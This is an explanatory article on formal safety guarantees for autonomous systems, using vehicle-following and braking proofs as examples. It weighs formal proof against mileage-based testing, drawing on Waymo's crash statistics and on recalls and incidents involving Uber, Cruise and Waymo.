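# Safety guarantees for autonomous systems and the formal methods behind them

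## What is a safety guarantee?

An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. By this definition, driverless taxis, delivery drones and the software that picks the next video on a phone are all autonomous systems. A safety guarantee for such a system is a theorem stating that the system meets a specification whenever certain assumptions hold. The specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do.

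The proofs come from formal methods, which *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) describes as mathematically defined techniques for specifying how a system should behave and reasoning about those specifications. A simple example can illustrate most of the vocabulary: a car that must not hit the vehicle ahead.

### The parts of a guarantee

*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proves that cars following a certain control rule never collide on a straight highway with any number of lanes and cars. The proof starts with two cars in one lane, a leader and a follower, and this case already contains every part of a guarantee.

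It has a model, which is a mathematical description of everything the system can do. Position changes at the rate given by speed, and speed at the rate given by acceleration. The leader may brake, coast or accelerate as it likes, up to a maximum acceleration A and a maximum deceleration B. The follower makes a fresh choice at least once every ε seconds. It may always brake, with a deceleration between b (the weakest emergency braking the model allows) and B, and once it has stopped it may stay where it is. For anything else it needs room. With x and v for the follower's position and speed, and X and V for the leader's, the follower may hold its speed or accelerate only while

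x + v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) < X + V²/(2B)

The left side is the point where the follower would stop if it accelerated as hard as it could for ε seconds and then braked at the weakest rate, b. The right side is the point where the leader would stop if it braked as hard as possible now.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second. The leader can stop in 56.25 metres. The follower could travel 15.25 metres and reach 31 metres per second before it reacts, then need another 96.1 metres to stop, for a total of 111.35 metres. The gap must therefore exceed the difference, 55.1 metres. Otherwise, the rule allows a moving follower only to brake.

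The theorem also depends on conditions outside the controller. It assumes that every car's emergency braking lies between b and B, that sensor and radio updates are accurate and arrive within ε seconds, that the lane is straight, and that the follower starts at a safe distance. Loos and colleagues left sensor inaccuracy and curved lanes to future work. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016) makes similar assumptions in its theorem for cars that exchange radio messages. It requires known limits on braking and acceleration, and known bounds on message delay and on the time between messages. It concludes that the controller will never lead the follower to "actively collide" with another vehicle, a wording that seems to leave out crashes that someone else causes.

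The specification in the running case requires the follower to stay behind the leader at all times. To prove this, Loos and colleagues used a stronger condition: the follower is behind the leader and would also stop behind it if both braked now, the follower at b and the leader at B. At 30 metres per second, this requires a gap of more than 33.75 metres. The condition is an invariant, meaning that if it holds at the start, no move the rule allows can break it, so it holds forever. They did the proof in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

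Guarantees also differ in strength. This one holds in every run of the model, for every positive b, every B at least as large as b and every reaction time, not just for the figures above. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write such guarantees as φ → [α]ψ, which means that if the initial condition φ holds, every run of the model α leads to a state that satisfies ψ. A weaker guarantee gives only a probability, for instance that the chance of a collision on a given trip is below one in a million. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built both kinds of protection into simulated cars, as "shields" that aim to prevent collisions either outright or with a stated probability.

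Some systems are too complex for a direct proof of safety. For these, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes more modest aims: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, or estimating the probability of failure. An estimated probability is useful, but it isn't a guarantee unless someone proves a bound on its error.

### Safety and liveness

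"Safety" has a technical meaning that is narrower than the ordinary one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) builds on a distinction between safety and liveness properties that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A safety property requires that some bad thing, such as a collision, never happens. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as a car reaching its destination. However badly a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy a liveness property.

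A parked car satisfies the first of these requirements and fails the second. A car that brakes to a halt and never moves again complies with the theorem of Loos and colleagues, because their rule lets the follower brake at any time and stand still once it has stopped. As a rule of thumb, a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties, as the software newsletter Computer Things puts it, but there are exceptions under the 1985 definition. For example, "the car arrives within an hour" is formally a safety property, since the sixtieth minute is an identifiable point of failure, and the parked car violates it.

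The two kinds of property also need different evidence. Tripakis (2019) notes in *Formal Specification* that a violation of safety shows up in a finite run, while a violation of liveness takes an infinite one. For example, a dashcam recording can establish that a car hit something, but no recording, however long, can establish that the car will never arrive. Safety proofs rest on invariants, while liveness proofs usually show that some quantity, such as the number of junctions left on the route, keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so proving that a car will "drive to the airport without hitting anything" can be split into proving that it hits nothing and proving that it arrives.

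### Judging a proof method

A counterexample is a specific run that breaks the specification. For example, suppose that, with the figures above and a gap of 40 metres, the follower ignores the rule and accelerates just as the leader brakes fully. The leader stops 96.25 metres from where the follower began, but the follower needs 111.35 metres to stop, so this run refutes any claim that 40 metres is enough.

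A method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. A checker that tried ten gentle stops by the leader and then certified the 40-metre gap would be unsound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A complete checker would eventually return a verdict on any gap, including one a few centimetres above or below the limit.

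Many methods give up completeness for speed by using an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains everything the system can do and perhaps more. Suppose a checker assumes the lead car can stop instantly. A real car stops more gradually, so any gap the checker approves is safe. But the checker requires 111.35 metres where 55.1 would be enough, so it cannot approve a car that follows safely 60 metres behind. Loos and colleagues used an over-approximation for lane changes, treating a car as present in both lanes throughout the manoeuvre so that they didn't have to model its curved path.

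### The sense-decide-act loop

An autonomous car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the scene, and perception software turns their signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go. A planner picks a route, a manoeuvre and a path, and control software turns the path into commands for brake, throttle and steering. The car then moves, which changes what the sensors detect in the next cycle. Engineers call the controller, together with the physical system it senses and acts on, a closed loop.

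Learned components get their behaviour from fitting to data instead of from written rules. They are usually neural networks and are used mostly for sensing, because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably recognise a bus from pixels. Prediction is often learned too, and planning can be either learned or rule-based. Luckcuck recommends explicit, logic-based methods for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, where engineers can inspect them, and would confine learning to tasks such as vision. Low-level control has traditionally relied on differential equations and hand-written code, though some developers now train a single network to do everything from processing camera images to steering.

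The two-car theorem covers decision-making. It simplifies how decisions are carried out, since a chosen acceleration takes effect at once in the model. It also assumes that sensing is accurate ("updates are accurate"), which in a real car usually depends on a neural network.

### How a proved system can still do harm

The seL4 project, which maintains an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The textbook chapter *Safety* gives three reasons accidents can still happen after a proof: behaviour missing from the formal model, wrong assumptions about the environment, and incomplete requirements.

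The instant brakes of the two-car model are an example of missing behaviour, because real brakes take time to act. If they need 0.3 seconds, a follower at 31 metres per second travels another 9.3 metres before it begins to slow. A follower that kept a 56-metre gap would have obeyed the rule and could still hit the leader. The theorem would remain true of the model, but it would not cover this car. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" when the real system does not fit the model.

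An assumption can also fail on a particular day. On ice, the follower's deceleration might drop from 5 to 2 metres per second squared, and stopping from 31 metres per second would then take 240 metres. A less obvious failure occurred in San Francisco on March 23, 2023, when a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the rear section of the bus had hidden the front section from view. The software wrongly estimated that the front was still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

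The recall report mentions no formal proof, so the crash is only an analogue, though a close one. If the car had been running the two-car rule, the premise of accurate information about the leader would have failed. If engineers had instead proved the car safe on a model in which a bus keeps moving the way its front section last moved, the fault would have been in the model. Whether the fault is in a premise or in the model therefore depends partly on what the engineers wrote down as a premise. This is one argument for long, explicit lists of premises. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code among the things its proofs assume are correct, so that a reviewer knows where to look.

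The remaining possibility is that the specification omits the harm. The two-car rule covers only collisions with the car ahead, so it lets the follower brake at any moment, for no reason. This is harmless in the many-car version, where every car behind keeps its own safe distance, but drivers in real traffic may not. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking by Zoox's robotaxis had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox conceded that its software may have braked "unnecessarily hard".

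Other harms have even less to do with a rule about distance. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) is a notice for a second Cruise recall, over what the car does after a collision. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, days after California barred its cars from freeways. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had entered closed lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

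Engineers distinguish verification, the question of "Am I building the product right?", from validation, the question of "Am I building the right product?" Luckcuck quotes both questions from the software engineer Barry Boehm. A proof can settle the first but leaves the second open because, as Pezze and Young observe in their textbook on software testing, people write specifications and therefore make mistakes in them.

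### How exactly can harm be stated?

The usefulness of a safety proof depends a good deal on whether the harm can be specified. No agreed measure ranks autonomous systems by how exactly their harms can be specified, so the order below, from most to least exact, is rough.

| System | Harm that a specification could name | How exact it is | Typical time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Two aircraft come closer than a set distance | Very: a few positions and speeds | Seconds to a minute |
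| Cars | Contact with another road user | Exact for contact, loose for closed lanes or a police officer's signals | Seconds |
| Drones | Contact, or flight outside permitted airspace | Exact for position, loose for the risk to people below | Seconds |
| Drug dosing | A drug level or body measurement leaves its safe range | Exact once a doctor sets the range, which varies between patients | Minutes to days |
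| Recommendation systems | Damage to a viewer's mental health, or social polarisation | Poor: no agreed threshold | Weeks to years |

Harms that happen quickly tend to be easier to define exactly, because most are physical and can be described with geometry. They also leave a person little time to step in, which makes a proof more valuable. Drug dosing is an intermediate case, since a nurse may have hours to notice a bad trend.

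Harm from recommendation systems is hard to define as a safety violation, as well as hard to measure. The 1985 definition of a safety property requires an identifiable point at which the bad thing has happened, and nobody can identify the video after which a viewer's mental health was beyond repair. A rule such as "no more than three videos about dieting in an hour" meets this requirement, and engineers could prove that a system obeys it, but the viewer might still come to harm.

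## Why do autonomous systems need more than testing?

Whether a company that can test-drive cars for millions of miles also needs proofs depends mostly on how rare the failure is. Test driving can measure how often cars bump into things. Measuring how often they kill people is much harder, and measuring failure rates as low as aviation demands is unrealistic. Test driving does exercise the real brakes, cameras and roads, whereas a proof covers only a model and takes a lot of expert work.

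### How many miles demonstrate a rare failure rate?

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal failure in every mile. The probability that it gets through one mile safely is 1 − p, and the probability that it gets through n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. A dangerous car can survive a short test by luck. To reach the usual 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the test must be so long that a car with a rate of p or worse would pass at most 5% of the time:

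(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so

n ≥ 2.996/p ≈ 3/p

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, it takes about three million failure-free miles to show that a failure happens less than once in a million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the formula to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With p at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

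Newer death rates barely change the result. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 1.10 for 2025, and with that rate the result becomes 272 million miles. The latest estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the result to 294 million. The full-year 2025 rate is probably the better benchmark, since the rate for the first half of that year was lower, at 1.05.

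These distances assume that nobody dies during the test. After one death, supporting the same claim takes about 4.74/p miles, or 431 million at the 2025 rate. Even a car five times safer than the average human driver would have a 45% chance of at least one death over 272 million miles, and so of failing the test.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far they would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing that they are 20% better than human drivers, if they are.

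| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no failures | Miles to measure the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

A large fleet can drive the miles needed to assess injury and crash rates, but assessing death rates takes far more. Smaller improvements also take more miles to show, and showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion. Pre-launch tests cover far fewer miles. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that California requires 50,000 miles at each phase of testing for light vehicles. Driving that distance without a death rules out only death rates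 more than 5,000 times the rate for human drivers.

### One failure in a billion hours

Decades earlier, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* had made the same argument about software for aircraft and other life-critical machines. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered systems whose maximum acceptable chance of failure is between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 of them.

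Their worked example sets an even stricter limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, ten thousand copies would have to run for 114 years before one failure could be expected. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

Engineers had hoped to avoid this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the bugs that testers have already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried one on an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug needed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

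Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The reliability calculation multiplies the versions' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. Testing faster than real time helps when a system rarely receives inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing to show that it meets the target. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

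The paper also notes that software doesn't wear out, so it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. This makes proof attractive, because a proof of correctness covers every input at once and takes no more work when the dangerous input is rarer. The two-car theorem of Loos and colleagues, for example, applies equally to a braking pattern that occurs daily and to one that occurs once in a billion hours.

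This doesn't amount to a one-in-a-billion claim about a real car. If brakes fall below their assumed strength once in 100,000 hours, the guarantee fails to hold that often, and only measurement can establish that rate. The benefit is that some assumptions are much easier to test than a whole car. Kalra and Paddock point out that manufacturers can test parts such as airbags in a laboratory because their operating conditions are well defined. Brakes are similar, but perception is not, because nobody can list everything a camera might face.

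### What Waymo's record shows

The field evidence on crashes and injuries is now good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. It found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

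Most of the work went into making the robotaxi and human crash data comparable. People leave around half of all crashes unreported, while federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, as well as incidents that happened on private land or with the automation switched off. They then judged, from the damage and injuries, whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes that met it, over about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these with crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years.

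Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes. The true rates would be equal only if the researchers had missed about 140 reportable Waymo crashes, which seems unlikely. Chance doesn't explain the difference either, because the uncertainty from counting 64 crashes is about 25% by Kalra and Paddock's formula.

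The advantage varied a lot by city, however. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. IIHS also complained that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

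Waymo's mileage has since grown more than fivefold. In September 2026 Waymo reported over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June, across Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It calculated that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human benchmarks predict, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. These are the company's own figures, but IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes for the earlier period, which is almost the same.

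Waymo's post gives no separate figure for deaths. At the national rate for 2025, 270 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, which is too few to support a comparison. Even a record with no deaths would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.10. Any death would raise that limit. The national rate is also a crude benchmark for urban robotaxis, since it includes rural roads and motorcycles.

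The figures for serious injuries offer indirect evidence about deaths. According to Waymo's safety dashboard, its cars had 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark through the end of March 2026. That is a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Many of the same factors make crashes cause serious injury or death, so it would be surprising if Waymo's cars killed people more often than human drivers do, though nobody has measured this.

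### Why old miles are weak evidence about new conditions

All of this arithmetic treats p as fixed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the researcher Lorenzo Strigini says this assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. In practice, both change. Bryan Reimer of MIT says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier.

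A strict tester would restart the mileage count after every software update. Waymo's dashboard total for the five cities was about 221 million miles at the end of March, and the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the company would have to freeze its software for about 16 months to collect 272 million miles on one version, leaving known faults unfixed in the meantime. Most updates change little, so discarding all the earlier evidence each time would be unreasonable. But deciding how much of it still counts requires an argument about what the update can affect, and that argument can't be made from mileage alone.

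The same difficulty arises in new places, as the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco suggests. Through the end of March, Waymo had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix and 5.4 million in Atlanta. Road type also matters. On its safety hub, Waymo compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, so the public can learn little there about freeways.

A fault that appears only in bad weather can stay hidden through years of driving on dry roads. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, the software might slow the car and then drive it into standing water.

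Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests. A computer can simulate billions of miles of driving, with as many floods as its programmers like, but the rule of three then limits the failure rate only inside the simulator. If the simulator's designers never thought of a situation that causes one death every 50 million miles on real roads, a car could complete ten billion simulated miles without a death and still be almost twice as deadly as a human driver.

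Engineers can check a simulator against real traffic, but they have the least real data on the rare situations that matter most. A proof also depends on how accurate its model is, but it covers every run of that model, while simulation covers only a sample.

### What testing missed

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. The car's operator was not watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

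A proof about the planner alone would not have helped here, because the planner was working from wrong predictions. A proof on a more cautious model, in which any unidentified object could move in any direction at walking speed, might have saved the pedestrian. Under that model, the car would have had to brake early, and it could have stopped from about 43 miles per hour in less than four seconds by braking at 5 metres per second squared. Anyone using a narrower model would at least have had to list "nobody crosses outside a crosswalk" as an assumption.

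On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to a California State Assembly document.

A collision-avoidance theorem doesn't cover what a car does after a collision. Engineers could have written a separate rule for that, such as "after contact with a person, stay still until a human has checked", and proving that the control software obeys it would be fairly easy. But someone would have had to think of the rule first, and the proof would assume that the car can tell when it has hit a person, which this car could not.

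Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows how hard it can be to confirm a fix. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona from early April, in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and began restoring the service in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, and six days later California banned Waymo from freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's regulator cited "recurring incursions".

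Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these incidents do not appear in its crash statistics. Engineers could prove that a car never enters a lane that its perception software marks as closed, but that proof would probably not have revealed the problem either, because these cars had failed to recognise the signs.

Stopping for school buses is a more promising case for proof. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the bus turned off its lights or retracted the arm. The rule can be stated exactly. A car that has stopped for a bus must stay stopped until both signals have ended. If the cars sensed the signals correctly and the fault was in the decision logic, trying to prove that the logic followed this rule could have exposed the error before any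 child was at risk.

### Are good field statistics enough?

Some people think a good safety record is all the public needs. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, said in response to the IIHS study that the matter should be decided by consistent data over millions of miles, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video". The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin goes further. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that he draws a comparison with medical trials, which doctors sometimes end early because withholding such an effective treatment would be wrong.

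This is a strong argument for letting Waymo's cars stay on the streets where they have already driven tens of millions of miles. More than 36,000 people died on US roads in 2025, and holding back a safer driver means more deaths. No existing theorem covers a whole robotaxi, including its perception, so we can judge whether these cars injure fewer people better from the statistics than from any available proof.

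However, the medical comparison weakens over time because a robotaxi gets new software, whereas a drug keeps the same formula after its trial ends. A new company also has no record, and it can build one only by exposing the public to an untested car. The method requires countable failures, so it is poorly suited to recommendation systems.

Averages are also slow to reveal a new fault, and every car with the same software shares it. Suppose an update causes one extra death every ten million miles. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, the fleet would cover that distance in less than three weeks, and the fault would not show up in the death statistics until it had killed someone. A proof can catch the fault before the update reaches any car if the fault breaks a rule that engineers have written down and lies in code that they know how to verify.

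## How is conventional software proved safe?

Conventional software consists of explicit rules, so a proof can follow it step by step. There are three main methods. Model checking searches every state of a finite model. Deductive verification turns a program and its specification into formulas for an automatic solver. In interactive theorem proving, a person (or, increasingly, an AI model) writes the argument and a small program checks each step.

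### Model checking

A driverless metro train, for example, must never move with its door open. Two programs run at the same time. The drive controller checks that the door is closed, switches on a "ready" flag and, a moment later, starts the train if the flag is on. The door controller may open or close the door whenever the train is stopped. A state records whether the door is open, whether the train is moving and whether the flag is on, so there are eight possible states.

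The model checker begins with the door open, the train standing and the flag off. The only possible move is to close the door. After that, the door can reopen, which returns the system to its initial state, or the drive controller can switch on the flag. With the flag on, the train can start, but the door can also reopen. If it does, the flag stays on, so the train can start with its door open. The checker reports this run as a counterexample: the door closes, the flag goes on, the door reopens and the train starts. Testers could easily miss it, because the door has to reopen in the short gap between the flag going on and the train starting.

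Suppose the engineers now make the door controller switch off the flag whenever it opens the door. The checker searches again and finds that the system can reach only four states, all safe. Every move from those four leads to one of them, so the property holds for runs of any length.

For a finite model, this method is sound and complete, and the user doesn't have to invent a proof. But each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so a hundred variables give about 10³⁰ states. To keep this manageable, model checkers represent large sets of states as single formulas, or check only runs up to a certain length, which gives no guarantee about longer runs.

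*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a yearly competition for automatic verification tools, many of which combine model checking with other techniques. The 2026 edition evaluated 61 tools for the programming language C on 36,402 tasks. One task might be to check whether a program can misuse memory, overflow an integer or run forever. Some tasks come from Linux device drivers, and 836 come from an Intel module that isolates virtual machines. Because verification tools can have bugs, the organisers also used separate programs to examine 229,118 "witnesses", the evidence that the tools produce to support their verdicts.

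### Deductive verification

Positions and speeds are real numbers, so no program can check all of a vehicle's states one at a time. Deductive verification uses formulas to reason about all values at once. The programmer writes a precondition, which must hold when a function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. A tool then uses a solver to look for values that satisfy the precondition but lead to a violation of the postcondition. If there are none, the function meets its specification. If the solver finds some, they form a counterexample. The solver may also run out of time, and then the programmer has to add hints.

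*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an operating system's memory management. The function takes a number w and returns 2ʷ − 1, the highest address that fits in w bits. The precondition is that w is between 32 and 52, and the postcondition is that the result is below 2⁵². The solver confirms that no allowed w breaks this limit and that the subtraction never goes below zero. If a programmer extended the precondition to 53, the solver could return 53 as a counterexample. Each call to the function needs a proof that its w is in range, so engineers can split the proof of a large program into many small proofs.

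Loops are harder to verify because they may repeat any number of times. The programmer supplies an invariant, and the solver checks that it holds before the loop, that one pass preserves it and that it implies the postcondition. Invariants can be long. Yang and colleagues found a loop with 149 lines of invariants in Atmosphere, a verified operating system.

### A braking proof in full

Vehicle control software is also a loop, but the vehicle keeps moving between decisions. Computer scientists call such a mixture of software steps and continuous motion a hybrid system. André Platzer, who helped prove the two-car theorem, developed a logic for hybrid systems in which differential equations can appear as steps of a program. The example below is a standard one from this work.

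A vehicle at position x with speed v must stop before it passes a point m, such as the end of a track. It can brake with deceleration b or speed up with acceleration A, and its controller makes a new choice at least once every ε seconds. In Platzer's notation, the whole system is

((a := −b ∪ (?C; a := A)); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})*

The symbol ∪ stands for a choice between braking and accelerating, and ?C permits acceleration only if condition C holds. The part in braces lets the vehicle move for up to ε seconds without rolling backwards, and the star repeats everything any number of times. The problem is to find a condition C that keeps x from ever exceeding m.

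Braking to a halt from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres. The vehicle can therefore still stop in time if x + v²/(2b) ≤ m, which is the same as

v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

This is the invariant. We assume that it holds at the start. The invariant implies the specification because v² is never negative and b is positive, so m − x can't be negative either. We still have to show that neither choice can break the invariant.

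While the vehicle brakes, v² changes at the rate 2v × (−b), or −2bv. The right side, 2b(m − x), also changes at the rate −2bv, because x grows at the rate v. Both sides fall equally fast, so the inequality stays true.

If the vehicle accelerates for t seconds, it reaches position x + vt + At²/2 and speed v + At. The invariant must hold there too:

(v + At)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vt − At²/2)

Multiplying out and moving everything except 2b(m − x) to the other side gives

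2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(At² + 2tv)

The right side grows with t, so the worst moment is the last one before the controller chooses again, at t = ε. The vehicle may therefore accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

At 20 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and ε = 0.5, the right side is 400 + 7 × 20.5 = 543.5, and dividing by 2b gives a distance of 54.35 metres. In half a second the vehicle would cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, and it would then need 44.1 metres to stop.

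A programmer might have used the invariant itself as the condition for accelerating, since it means that the vehicle can still stop. At 20 metres per second, this condition would let the vehicle accelerate when it is 40 metres from m, and the vehicle would overshoot by 14.35 metres. The proof would fail at the acceleration step and so expose the mistake.

Once someone has supplied the invariant, a computer can finish the proof. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide whether any statement built from polynomial inequalities over the real numbers is true, although it can be very slow when there are many variables. The two-car rule of Loos and colleagues comes from the same calculation, with the lead car's stopping point in place of m.

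### Interactive theorem proving

Automatic solvers can't prove some theorems, such as the claim that an entire operating-system kernel behaves as its designers intended. People prove these with proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). The user states a theorem and chooses a strategy. For example, the user might choose induction to prove that the braking loop is safe after any number of passes. The assistant then generates two goals, which are to prove that the vehicle is safe before the first pass and that each pass preserves the invariant. The user breaks these goals into smaller ones until each follows from a rule of logic or an earlier theorem.

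Search programs can fill in many of the steps of a proof, but a small checker has to accept every one. A bug in a search program can waste time but can't get a false theorem past a correct checker. KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover used for the two-car theorem, follows this design, and its soundness depends on a core of about 1,700 lines of code.

The design also works for very long proofs. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read, but Lean checked all of it. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

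### Four landmark projects

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Engineers had developed its safety-critical software with the B method, created by the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. Engineers using this method start with an abstract description of what the software must do, then add detail in stages until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. At each stage, another tool generates formulas that must be true for the new version to meet the requirements set by the previous one. For Line 14, engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which were translated into 86,000 lines of Ada code. Software automatically proved about 92% of the 27,800 formulas, and people proved the rest in roughly seven person-months. Abrial later reported that neither testing nor years of service had revealed a bug in the proved software.

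A proof about source code guarantees little about the running program if the compiler introduces errors when translating that code into machine instructions. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in 2009 that it had taken about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years.

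Proving the operating-system kernel seL4 correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, according to the 2009 figures given in *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025). That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C. The main theorem is functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what its specification allows. Further proofs show that programs running on the kernel can't change or read each other's data without permission. An autonomous vehicle could therefore run an entertainment system on the same computer as its brake control without letting a fault in one corrupt the other.

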